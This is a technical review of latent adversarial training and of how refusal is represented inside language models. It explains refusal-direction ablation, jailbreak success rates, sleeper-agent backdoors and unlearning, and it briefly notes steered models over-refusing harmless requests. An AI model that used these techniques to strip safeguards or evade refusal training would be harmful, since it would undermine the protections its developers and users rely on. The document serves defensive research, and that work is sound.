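# What latent adversarial training does to the internal representations of language models

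## Hidden states, refusal directions and adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network to behave well while an optimisation procedure, called the attacker, perturbs the vectors the network computes between input and output. Researchers first tried it mostly on image classifiers. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models of up to 7 billion parameters, hoping to fix failures that developers had not found. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used it against jailbreaks (prompts that draw out text a safety-trained model normally withholds), against hidden triggers, and to help erase unwanted knowledge.

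A network that behaves better under attack may have changed internally in quite different ways. Its internal vectors may now track something a person would recognise, such as whether a request is harmful, or they may only have become harder to shift. Outputs alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so the vectors have to be examined directly.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Each token enters as a vector, its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer adds two updates to the vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens; the other comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out some details, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024),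 in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, write the step for one token at layer *l* as

h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

where a is the attention output, m is the MLP output and h is the token's hidden state, or activation. Because layers only add, the hidden state behaves like a running sum that every layer reads from and writes to. Its usual name is the residual stream, a term that Yu and colleagues credit to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into scores for the next token.

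A hidden state has 768 coordinates in a small model and several thousand in a larger one, and a single coordinate rarely has a meaning people can identify. The common working hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in this space, and that the further a hidden state extends along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers have found such directions for concepts such as sentiment, truth and the language of a text. The main evidence is that adding or removing a direction often changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, though this does not show that every concept works this way.

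### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that governs whether a chat model declines a request. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the hidden states at the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean hidden state on harmful requests − mean hidden state on harmless requests

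Each layer and token position yields one such vector. The team tested these vectors on separate instructions and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best produced it when added, with little change to other behaviour.

Removing a direction is called ablation. With r scaled to length 1, ablation replaces each hidden state x by

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that part of x. If r is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4), the result is (0, 4), so the part perpendicular to r is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues applied this ablation at every layer and token in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions. Adding r instead caused refusals, even of harmless requests; one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

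The effect varied between models. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers 79% of the time after a permanent version of the edit, while Llama-2 7B did so 23% of the time. Without Llama-2's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), its rate rose to 80%. Editing the direction is therefore a very effective way to control refusal, but context can still compensate for the direction's removal.

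Ablation also requires choosing a zero point. The hidden states of harmless requests may not average zero along r, so setting a state's r-component to zero may give a state that no ordinary text would produce. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports a model whose output became nonsense for this reason. Yu and colleagues therefore add back the average r-component of harmless requests. They call this refusal feature ablation, and their method, ReFAT, trains a model to refuse while the ablation is applied.

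The recipe is still in use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not refuse, whereas Arditi and colleagues contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones. The two contrasts would be the same if a model refused all harmful requests and nothing else. Real models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, so it is unclear what r encodes.

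### Harmfulness, refusal and the shape of refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that r mostly encodes the act of refusing. According to their summary on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful. At the end of the prompt, a few formatting tokens later, they cluster by whether the model goes on to refuse.

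To test causation, the team appended a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer unchanged. This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that refusal steering leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged, because "No" is itself a refusal-like word that such steering would favour anyway. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of them as harmful. A later fine-tuning method, *HARC* (2026), builds on this separation by deliberately coupling the two directions.

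Refusal may need more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, rather than averages of hidden states, to search for vectors that have the right effects on refusal. They found cones of such vectors. Each cone is the set of all non-negative combinations of a few perpendicular vectors, and any direction inside it works as a refusal direction. The cones had up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models.

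Perpendicular vectors are not necessarily independent, because ablating one can weaken another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore required that ablating either direction not change how strongly the other was present at any layer. Several directions passed this test, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together broke refusal more often than removing the difference of means. Such a search could find directions that affect refusal when a researcher manipulates them but that no real prompt affects. The team tested one of the directions they found and showed that adversarial text could suppress it, jailbreaking the model 36% of the time.

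In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for non-compliance with eleven kinds of request, including unsafe, underspecified and impossible ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular). Yet adding any of them raised refusal in nearly the same way, on both harmful and harmless requests. Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the other kinds of request. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that hidden states vary along more dimensions for mistaken refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones.

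Some researchers therefore ablate a whole subspace. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) looks for *k* perpendicular vectors whose joint removal suppresses refusal, partly to check whether a safety-trained model still encodes harmful knowledge. This matters for studying the effects of training because a model that still refuses after one direction is ablated may be refusing through the others.

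### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers train to read one piece of information from hidden states. They collect hidden states with known labels, fit the probe on some and test it on the rest. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard works similarly, classifying an instruction by the cluster of hidden states it falls nearest to. On harmful prompts that used persuasion, run through Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe text. A successful probe shows that the information is present and readable, but researchers need an intervention such as ablation to test whether the model uses it.

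A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a long list of numbers, almost all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Each entry in the list, called a feature, has its own direction, so the rebuilt state is a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trains SAEs on ordinary and adversarially trained copies of GPT-2 Small, whose hidden state has 768 coordinates. The dictionary has 12,288 features, and about 32 are active for any token. After training, researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Joad and colleagues, for example, picked out features that are active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They found a core shared across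 kinds of refusal and a long tail tied to particular styles. The dictionary is itself a product of training, and it reconstructs the hidden state only approximately.

### Backdoors and unlearning

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. People usually plant one by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. Because the trigger can be almost anything, a developer who does not know it can test the model extensively without finding the backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a "sleeper agent" from Hubinger and colleagues that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training without the trigger could strengthen that backdoor.

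Unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model. It began as a privacy measure, to undo the influence of particular records. With language models, the aim is increasingly to remove dangerous capabilities. It is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked, because a model that no longer answers questions on a subject may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it.

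### Adversarial training and the lesson from images

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make its average loss, a measure of error, small. Adversarial training makes the loss small under the worst perturbation from an allowed set:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here x is the input, y the correct output, δ the perturbation and ε the limit on its size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) framed the problem this way, as an inner maximisation by the attacker and an outer minimisation by the trainer. In practice, the attacker takes gradient steps on δ to raise the loss, then the trainer takes gradient steps on the model's parameters θ to lower it. LAT adds δ to a hidden state instead of the input.

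In image classifiers, this training seemed to change more than robustness. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that standard networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see and a tiny perturbation can reverse. To test this, they altered each training image very slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then gave it that class as its label. The resulting data set looked mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the invisible alterations must have carried predictive information. The account is incomplete because some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one network rather than any feature of the data, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged and *Adversarial Samples Are Not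 Created Equal* (2026) stresses.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, asked what replaces such features after adversarial training. They adjusted the pixels of one image until the network's last internal layer matched that of a second image. The result still looked like the first image when they used a standard network, but resembled the second when they used an adversarially trained one. In adversarially trained networks, maximising a single coordinate of that layer also produced recognisable visual features, which it usually does not do in standard networks. They reasoned that people ignore small pixel changes, so training a network to ignore them too pushes it toward the features people use.

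More recent tests qualify this. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measured the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard network on small images, this set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while natural images of the class had about 20. More robust networks had smaller sets, but even the most robust remained far from human perception, with partial resemblance for only a few classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. This is only weak evidence that the classifiers differ from people, because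 when two models disagree and a person must side with one of them, the pair averages 50% by construction. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

The image results are therefore a reason to ask the same question about language models, but only weak evidence that the answer will be the same. Engstrom and colleagues' explanation depends on perturbations that people would ignore. People don't perceive a language model's hidden states, so limiting the size of δ there doesn't guarantee that the perturbed state keeps its meaning.

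### Why attack the hidden states at all

LAT is motivated by a suspicion that ordinary fine-tuning, which scores a model's outputs and shapes its internal workings only indirectly, leaves unwanted capabilities in place. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that it largely suppresses these capabilities without removing them. Both they and Casper and colleagues use a comparison from Jain and colleagues, who likened fine-tuning to modifying a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. The evidence is that suppressed behaviour can easily be brought back, either by deleting some of a safety-trained model's weights or by fine-tuning it on a handful of examples. Arditi and colleagues easily switched off refusal by erasing one direction, which fits the same pattern.

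Casper and colleagues reasoned that an attack on hidden states could activate the mechanism behind a failure even when no developer had found an input that activates it, and that training against the attack would then have to address that mechanism. But LAT, too, scores only the output, so a model can meet the training objective either by losing the mechanism or by keeping it and preventing it from affecting the output.

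## Training a model against attacks on its hidden states

LAT divides the model into two parts at some layer. The first part, f, turns a text x into hidden states, one vector per token. The second part, g, turns those hidden states into output probabilities. Normally the model computes g(f(x)). During LAT, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the hidden states, so the model computes g(f(x) + δ), and the trainer then adjusts the parameters of both parts. Training can therefore make the model more robust by changing f to produce hidden states that are harder to disrupt, or by changing g to process them differently.

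### Untargeted LAT

The objective of Casper and colleagues differs from ordinary adversarial training only in where δ goes:

min over θ of the sum, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

As before, y is the desired output and ε limits the size of δ. This form is untargeted because δ only has to make y less likely, whatever the model produces instead.

The attacker looks for δ by projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts with δ at zero or a small random perturbation and repeatedly moves δ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step takes δ outside the allowed set, the attacker moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Most LAT experiments measure δ by its L2 norm, or Euclidean length, so the allowed set is a ball of radius ε and moving back means shrinking δ to length ε. After a fixed number of steps, the trainer takes a gradient step on θ with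 δ in place.

Casper and colleagues attack hidden states during training to fix failures that nobody has found, not because they expect anyone to tamper with the hidden states of a deployed model. Some points in the ball of allowed perturbations correspond to no text, because a layer's outputs do not fill the whole space. The attacker can therefore reach states that no known input produces, but some training may be wasted on states that never occur. To reduce this risk, the team clips the perturbed activations to the range of unperturbed activations in the same batch. This limit is loose because it restricts each coordinate separately and not their combinations.

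The control was training under random perturbations of the same length. LAT at the best layer usually gave better trade-offs between ordinary and robust performance than either random perturbations or ordinary adversarial training. LAT's improvement over adversarial training, measured by the area under the trade-off curve for unfamiliar attacks, was 68% for an image classifier but only 1.1% for a text classifier.

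### One attack step in numbers

Take a hidden state with only two coordinates, h = (2, 1), and suppose that the rest of the model decides whether to refuse by taking the dot product of h with a readout vector w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The refusal margin is

w·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns a margin m into a probability, here 0.88. If refusing is the desired behaviour, the loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13.

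The attacker lowers the margin fastest by moving h directly against w. With ε = 1.5, the worst perturbation is δ = −1.5w = (−0.9, −1.2), which moves h to (1.1, −0.2). The margin falls to 0.66 − 0.16 = 0.5, the refusal probability falls to 0.62, and the loss rises to 0.47. A perturbation of the same length at right angles to w would leave the margin at 2.0. Random noise is a weak attack because, in a space of several thousand dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to w.

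Training can then lower the loss by moving h further along w, for example to (2.6, 1.8). This raises the unperturbed margin to 3.0. The same attack now reduces it to 1.5, so the refusal probability under attack rises from 0.62 to 0.82. Refusal has become harder to remove, but w is unchanged, and h doesn't have to track harm any more accurately. The numbers would be the same if w responded to the word "bomb" rather than to harmful intent. A real model has more options, because later layers can also recompute the decision from other tokens or directions.

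### Targeted LAT

Making a language model less likely to refuse doesn't necessarily make it more likely to comply, as it would if those were the only two possible outputs. The model may produce gibberish instead. If an untargeted attack has this effect, training against it mostly teaches the model not to break down. Sheshadri and colleagues, whose 2024 paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, therefore use attacks that target a specific unwanted output.

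Each training example now has three parts: a prompt x, a desired completion y such as a refusal, and an unwanted completion ỹ such as a harmful answer. Write P(y) for the probability that the perturbed model g(f(x) + δ) assigns to y. The attacker adjusts δ to minimise

attack loss = −log P(ỹ) − log(1 − P(y))

and the trainer adjusts θ to minimise the same expression with the completions swapped:

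defence loss = −log P(y) − log(1 − P(ỹ))

In each formula, the first term makes one completion more likely and the second makes the other less likely. For the jailbreak experiments, Mistral-7B wrote the harmful requests, Zephyr-7B-Beta wrote the harmful answers and Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the refusals. The attacker therefore steers toward text from a different model, which the trained model might not have written itself.

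Sheshadri and colleagues perturb hidden states only at the prompt's tokens, because the attacker and the trainer score different completions of the same prompt. They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. They used four layers, spaced evenly through the network (layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 for jailbreaks), with a separate limit ε for each. The attacker optimises the four perturbations jointly, so a small change in one layer can prepare for a change in the next.

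A model could achieve a low defence loss by refusing every request. To prevent this, the trainer adds a loss on harmless conversations, always computed without a perturbation. For Llama-2, this was ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. For Llama-3, it was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and new models' output probabilities, which is zero when the two agree. The KL version generally preserved abilities better. It penalises changes to the model's outputs on harmless text but doesn't directly constrain its hidden states, so training can reorganise them even when this loss stays low.

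The same scheme carries over to other problems once the losses change:

- For backdoors, the team replaced the losses with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, relative to a frozen copy of itself. The attacker uses the same DPO loss with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. It never sees the trigger, only examples of harmful text.
- For unlearning, the attacker makes the text to be forgotten as likely as possible, and the trainer makes it unlikely despite the perturbation. A separate loss preserves performance on other text.
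- One unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on hidden states directly. It pulls the hidden states of dangerous text toward a fixed random vector while holding those of other text where they were. In the LAT version, the perturbation is present while the trainer does the pulling.

Of these methods, only RMU has a loss that specifies where hidden states should go. The other losses depend only on output probabilities. RMU's target is a random vector, so the loss gives no reason to expect the resulting hidden states to correspond to a concept.

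### The jailbreak results of 2024

Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with refusal training, which uses the same toward-and-away losses with no attacker. Their full recipe also included embedding-space adversarial training, in which the attacker perturbs the token embeddings before the first layer. On Llama-3-8B, they measured how often each kind of jailbreak succeeded:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Embedding-space training and LAT |
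|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG (a gradient-guided search for a suffix) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

Latent adversarial training slightly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. Refusal training alone left the score at 63.9%.

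The Llama-3 comparison has no model with embedding-space adversarial training alone, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of perturbing hidden layers. The Llama-2 experiments do include one. PAIR succeeded against it 3.0% of the time, down from 17.7%, and prefilling 4.3%, down from 27.7%, which left little room for LAT to improve on it. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the automated judge. With a second judge, PAIR's measured success rate against the original Llama-3 model was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, although the training methods ranked similarly. The team still found jailbreaks by hand, including a question about incendiary weapons presented as history homework.

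A direct comparison on Llama-3 supports using a targeted attack. Untargeted LAT harmed general performance less and was nearly as robust to most jailbreaks, but it did much worse against prefilling and GCG. Both attacks push the model toward the beginning of a compliant answer, as the targeted attacker does during training. One would expect this result if LAT protects best against attacks that push the model in ways similar to those used in training.

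Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour. They concluded that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this, and left the analysis of mechanisms to future work. The jailbreak results are weak evidence for removal, since suppressing the circuitry could have produced the same success rates.

### Refusal feature adversarial training

ReFAT replaces the search for δ with a perturbation that researchers already know how to compute. Jailbreak prompts tend to move hidden states against the refusal direction, according to Yu and colleagues, so they imitate a jailbreak by removing that direction. Their training loop has three parts:

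1. Every four training steps, run 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests through the current model. Use their average hidden states to recompute the refusal direction at each layer.
2. For each batch, decide at random, with probability 0.5, whether to remove the refusal direction. If so, remove it from the hidden states of the harmful requests only, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
3. Train the model to refuse the harmful requests, whether or not the direction is missing, and to answer the harmless ones normally.

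With p for the probability of removal, the average loss is

−p · log P(refusal | direction removed) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | hidden states intact) − log P(helpful answer | hidden states intact)

The team tried values of p from 0.25 to 1 and found that 0.5 best balanced safety under attack and safety without one. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

Recomputing the direction matters because training keeps changing the model. If training only rotated refusal to a new direction, an attack along the old one would soon stop working, and the model would seem robust. Recomputing the averages reveals the new direction. It would not reveal a change that left the two averages equal, which could happen if harmful requests on different subjects moved in opposite directions.

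There is some ambiguity about what "remove" means here. Refusal feature ablation, as Yu and colleagues define it, adds back the harmless average, but in training they leave that step out, because it takes time and brought little benefit. Their text describes what remains as removing the direction, but the loss and the pseudocode subtract the whole difference between the two averages. These are different operations. Suppose that, along the refusal direction, harmful requests average 5 and harmless ones 2, and that one particular request lies at 6:

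- Removing the component puts the request at 0.
- Setting the component to the harmless average puts it at 2.
- Subtracting the difference between the averages, which is 3, puts it at 3.

After either of the first two operations, all requests have the same value along this direction, so the model has to detect harm from other information. The subtraction preserves the differences between requests, so the model can still use the direction with a shifted threshold. Whether ReFAT forces a model to represent harm in some other way therefore depends on which operation the code performs.

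Yu and colleagues also argue that the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation. They compared it with 99 random vectors of the same length and ranked all 100 by their effect on the model's preference for refusing. Directions from the last few layers ranked near the worst. This is weak evidence for the claim, because the hidden states of Llama-3-8B have 4,096 coordinates, and the best of 99 random unit vectors would typically have a component of only about 0.04 along the direction that reduces refusal fastest. The test shows that the refusal direction is far more damaging than noise, but a gradient search among perturbations no longer than this one might find something much worse.

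The method's great advantage is speed. PGD needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass, which computes gradients, for every attack step. ReFAT needs only the forward passes that refresh the direction. At a batch size of 32, the 64 requests make two extra batches every four steps, or half a batch per step, which matches the cost that Yu and colleagues report:

| Method | What the attacker changes | Forward passes per step | Backward passes per step |
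|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| ReFAT | Hidden states, along the refusal direction | 1.5 | 1 |
| Embedding-space training | Token embeddings | 11 | 11 |
| LAT | Hidden states, in any direction | 11 | 11 |
| R2D2 | The text of the prompt, using GCG | 2,566 | 6 |

Sheshadri and colleagues similarly found that R2D2 used more than 700 times as many passes as LAT. Searching over text takes so much computation because tokens are discrete. The attacker can't take a small step from one word to the next, so it has to try many substitutions.

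ReFAT is faster than LAT, but its attacks are less varied. A LAT attacker can find a new direction for every prompt, while ReFAT always applies the direction computed from the averages. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT models resist refusal feature ablation far better than models trained in other ways, but ReFAT models were trained against this attack.

### Layers, perturbation sizes and instability

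Casper and colleagues chose the layer to attack by trying several and keeping the one with the best results. In transformers, this was a relatively early layer, such as layer 3 of 24 in their text classifier. An early perturbation passes through most of the network before it reaches the output, so it can affect more of the model's processing, and the model has more layers to correct it. A perturbation in the last layer acts almost directly on the output scores.

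The size limit, ε, is harder to set. LAT hardly differs from ordinary fine-tuning if ε is too small, while too large a value lets the attacker overwrite the hidden state, leaving the model little usable information about the prompt from which to produce the right output. When Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT with RMU and attacked two layers before the one that RMU modifies, they had to lower ε because the attacker otherwise prevented the model from unlearning at all.

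A ball also allows perturbations of the same size in every direction, although hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 4 along one axis and 0.5 along another. A perturbation of length 1.5 is less than half a standard deviation along the first axis but three standard deviations along the second, where it probably creates a state the model has never produced. Casper and colleagues tried a distance that adjusts for each neuron's typical range and saw no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues tried whitening, which rescales the space so that hidden states vary equally in all directions, hoping to keep the attacker on meaningful features. In their experiment on making a model forget Harry Potter, whitening came with weaker unlearning and a smaller loss of general ability, but they also switched to training a small set of add-on weights,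 so whitening may not have caused either change.

LAT is prone to instability because the trainer and the attacker optimise against each other, so each step by one changes the problem for the other. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the choice of data, layers and ε was influential, and that stable training depended on mixing in ordinary fine-tuning and on handling NaNs, the error values that a computer returns for undefined arithmetic. The −log(1 − P) terms are one likely source of NaNs, since these terms grow without limit as P approaches 1. An attempt to combine LAT with R2D2 was too unstable to use. ReFAT has a milder version of the problem, in that its models overfitted and became easier to attack after more than one pass through the data. In some settings, LAT has the opposite of its intended effect. For example, Casper and colleagues saw it strengthen a backdoor in a language model.

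This tuning makes it harder to say what LAT does to representations. Researchers choose the layers and ε that produce good behaviour, so the model they later examine reflects one successful configuration. Another configuration might have changed the hidden states differently.

### How researchers configured LAT in 2026

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used LAT as a baseline for their own defence, and in doing so ran one recipe on four models. The attacker perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with a limit of 6.0 and 16 PGD steps. The trainer ran for 500 steps and updated only low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to the frozen weights. In the table, safety is a score for resisting twelve kinds of jailbreak, fluency rates how well the model writes when answering plain harmful requests,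 and IFEval tests whether it follows instructions. All scores are out of 100, before and after LAT:

| Model | Safety | Fluency | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

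Llama became almost perfectly safe but lost much of its ability to write. Qwen's safety improved less, and it lost very little of its writing ability. A model that writes broken text can't give usable instructions, so part of Llama's safety score may reflect this damage. Such a score is not evidence that the model now represents harm more clearly.

The loss function may have contributed. Assogba and colleagues write the trainer's objective as the loss on the desired completion minus the loss on the harmful one, so the trainer can always lower it by making harmful text less likely. When the probability of the harmful completion, P(ỹ), falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, log P(ỹ) drops from −4.6 to −9.2, whereas −log(1 − P(ỹ)), the term that Sheshadri and colleagues use, only drops from 0.01 to 0.0001. Assogba and colleagues' formula also has no term for harmless data. They say they followed the original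 procedure, which has one, so the formula may be only shorthand for what they ran.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) instead adapts LAT to stop a model from repeating confidential parts of its input word for word, while still allowing it to answer questions about the input.

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce the computation LAT needs for language models that classify text, for example as spam. Their attack perturbs one layer at the last 20 tokens for eight PGD steps, and training minimises the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack. After searching for good settings, they chose layer 4 with ε = 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 8 with ε = 1.5 for Qwen-2.5-3B. The eight attack steps took about two thirds of the computation, so they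 ran the attack on a reduced copy of the model and applied the resulting perturbation δ to the full model.

The copy lacks a quarter of the MLP neurons. He and colleagues multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then delete the neurons with the smallest products. GCG attacks succeeded 33% of the time against a Pythia-1.4B model trained with this copy, compared with 95% when they deleted a random quarter instead. Most of the neurons they kept were in early and middle layers, which fits the earlier finding that those layers are good places to attack.

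They also reduced what the trainer updates. Their method freezes the whole model and learns one correction to the hidden state h at a single layer:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R defines 64 perpendicular directions, Rh is the position of h along them, and Wh + b is its learned replacement. The rest of h stays the same. Together the two changes cut the computation per step by 29.6% on average, but they made the model less robust than full LAT did. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% after full LAT and 97% with no defence.

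This is an unusually clear example of a method that makes a model more robust without removing what the attack exploited. The method leaves the original weights unchanged, so deleting the correction would bring the vulnerability back. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that the correction returns perturbed hidden states to roughly where they were before the attack. This makes the states harder to perturb but doesn't change what they encode. Full LAT can change every weight, so it could also change what the states encode.

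Robustness to perturbed hidden states does not always carry over to text attacks either. A study by He and colleagues tested this on a password-checking task with prompts of only 12 to 20 tokens, to which GCG added a 10-token suffix. The attack succeeded 88% of the time against full LAT, compared with 92% without any defence. R2D2, which trains on adversarial text, reduced the success rate to 4%. A suffix this long relative to the prompt may well move the hidden states further than the small perturbations used in LAT.

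## Defining the possible outcomes and choosing fair controls

Here, a representation is concept-like if, across contexts, it tracks a category that people recognise and the model uses it to make decisions about that category. It is perturbation-resistant if its effect on the output persists under every perturbation up to some size, whatever it encodes. A representation can have either property without the other. For example, a small perturbation can remove the effect of a direction that tracks harm accurately. LAT trains directly for resistance, so the open question is whether it also makes representations more concept-like.

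### What each outcome would look like

Researchers can separate the two outcomes by applying the same tests to a model before and after LAT. For the refusal direction, the results might look like this:

| Test | If the direction became more concept-like | If it only became harder to perturb |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility: people read the texts that lie furthest along the direction and describe what they share | Readers agree on a category more often than before | Readers agree no more often than before |
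| Causal use: researchers add or remove the direction | The model's judgements about harm change along with its refusals | Refusals change, perhaps only after a larger push |
| Selectivity: researchers check what else the edit changes | Fewer unrelated behaviours change than before | As many unrelated behaviours change as before |
| Transfer: researchers compute the direction on some requests and try it on other topics, phrasings and languages | It works on more of them than before | It works mainly on requests like those used in training |
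| Unbounded change: researchers retrain the model or edit its weights | Hidden states still separate harmful requests from harmless ones | The protection disappears once the change is large enough |

The comparison with the earlier model matters because ordinary chat models already pass some of these tests. Removing the refusal direction stops many of them from refusing, so the same result in a LAT model would not show that LAT improved anything. Legibility tests also need controls, because people can find a theme in almost any list of texts. The readers should not know which model a list came from, and a second group should try to use the readers' descriptions to predict which new texts activate the direction.

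Retraining tests something that LAT does not train for. LAT trains a model to withstand perturbations of limited size to its hidden states, whereas retraining changes the weights and has no fixed limit. What to measure after retraining depends on the purpose of the original training. If developers wanted to erase a backdoor or a body of knowledge, relearning it quickly suggests that the mechanism survived. If they wanted a better representation of harm, refusals are a poor measure of success, because Zhao and colleagues found that a model can learn to comply with harmful requests and still represent them as harmful.

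### Why robust training might produce cleaner features

The main theoretical reason to hope for concept-like representations is superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the hidden state h as a sum of feature directions vᵢ, each multiplied by that feature's activation aᵢ. If each direction has length 1, reading feature j with a dot product gives

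vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summing over every other feature i

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because an ordinary input activates few features at once, but an attacker can choose a combination that never occurs naturally. Suppose a hundred features each have a dot product of 0.05 with feature j. Activating one of them by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the reading, but activating all of them by 0.1 each adds 0.5.

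*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features per dimension in a small artificial network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a version of this network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. They also tested for an effect in the opposite direction and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. Ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as robust ones.

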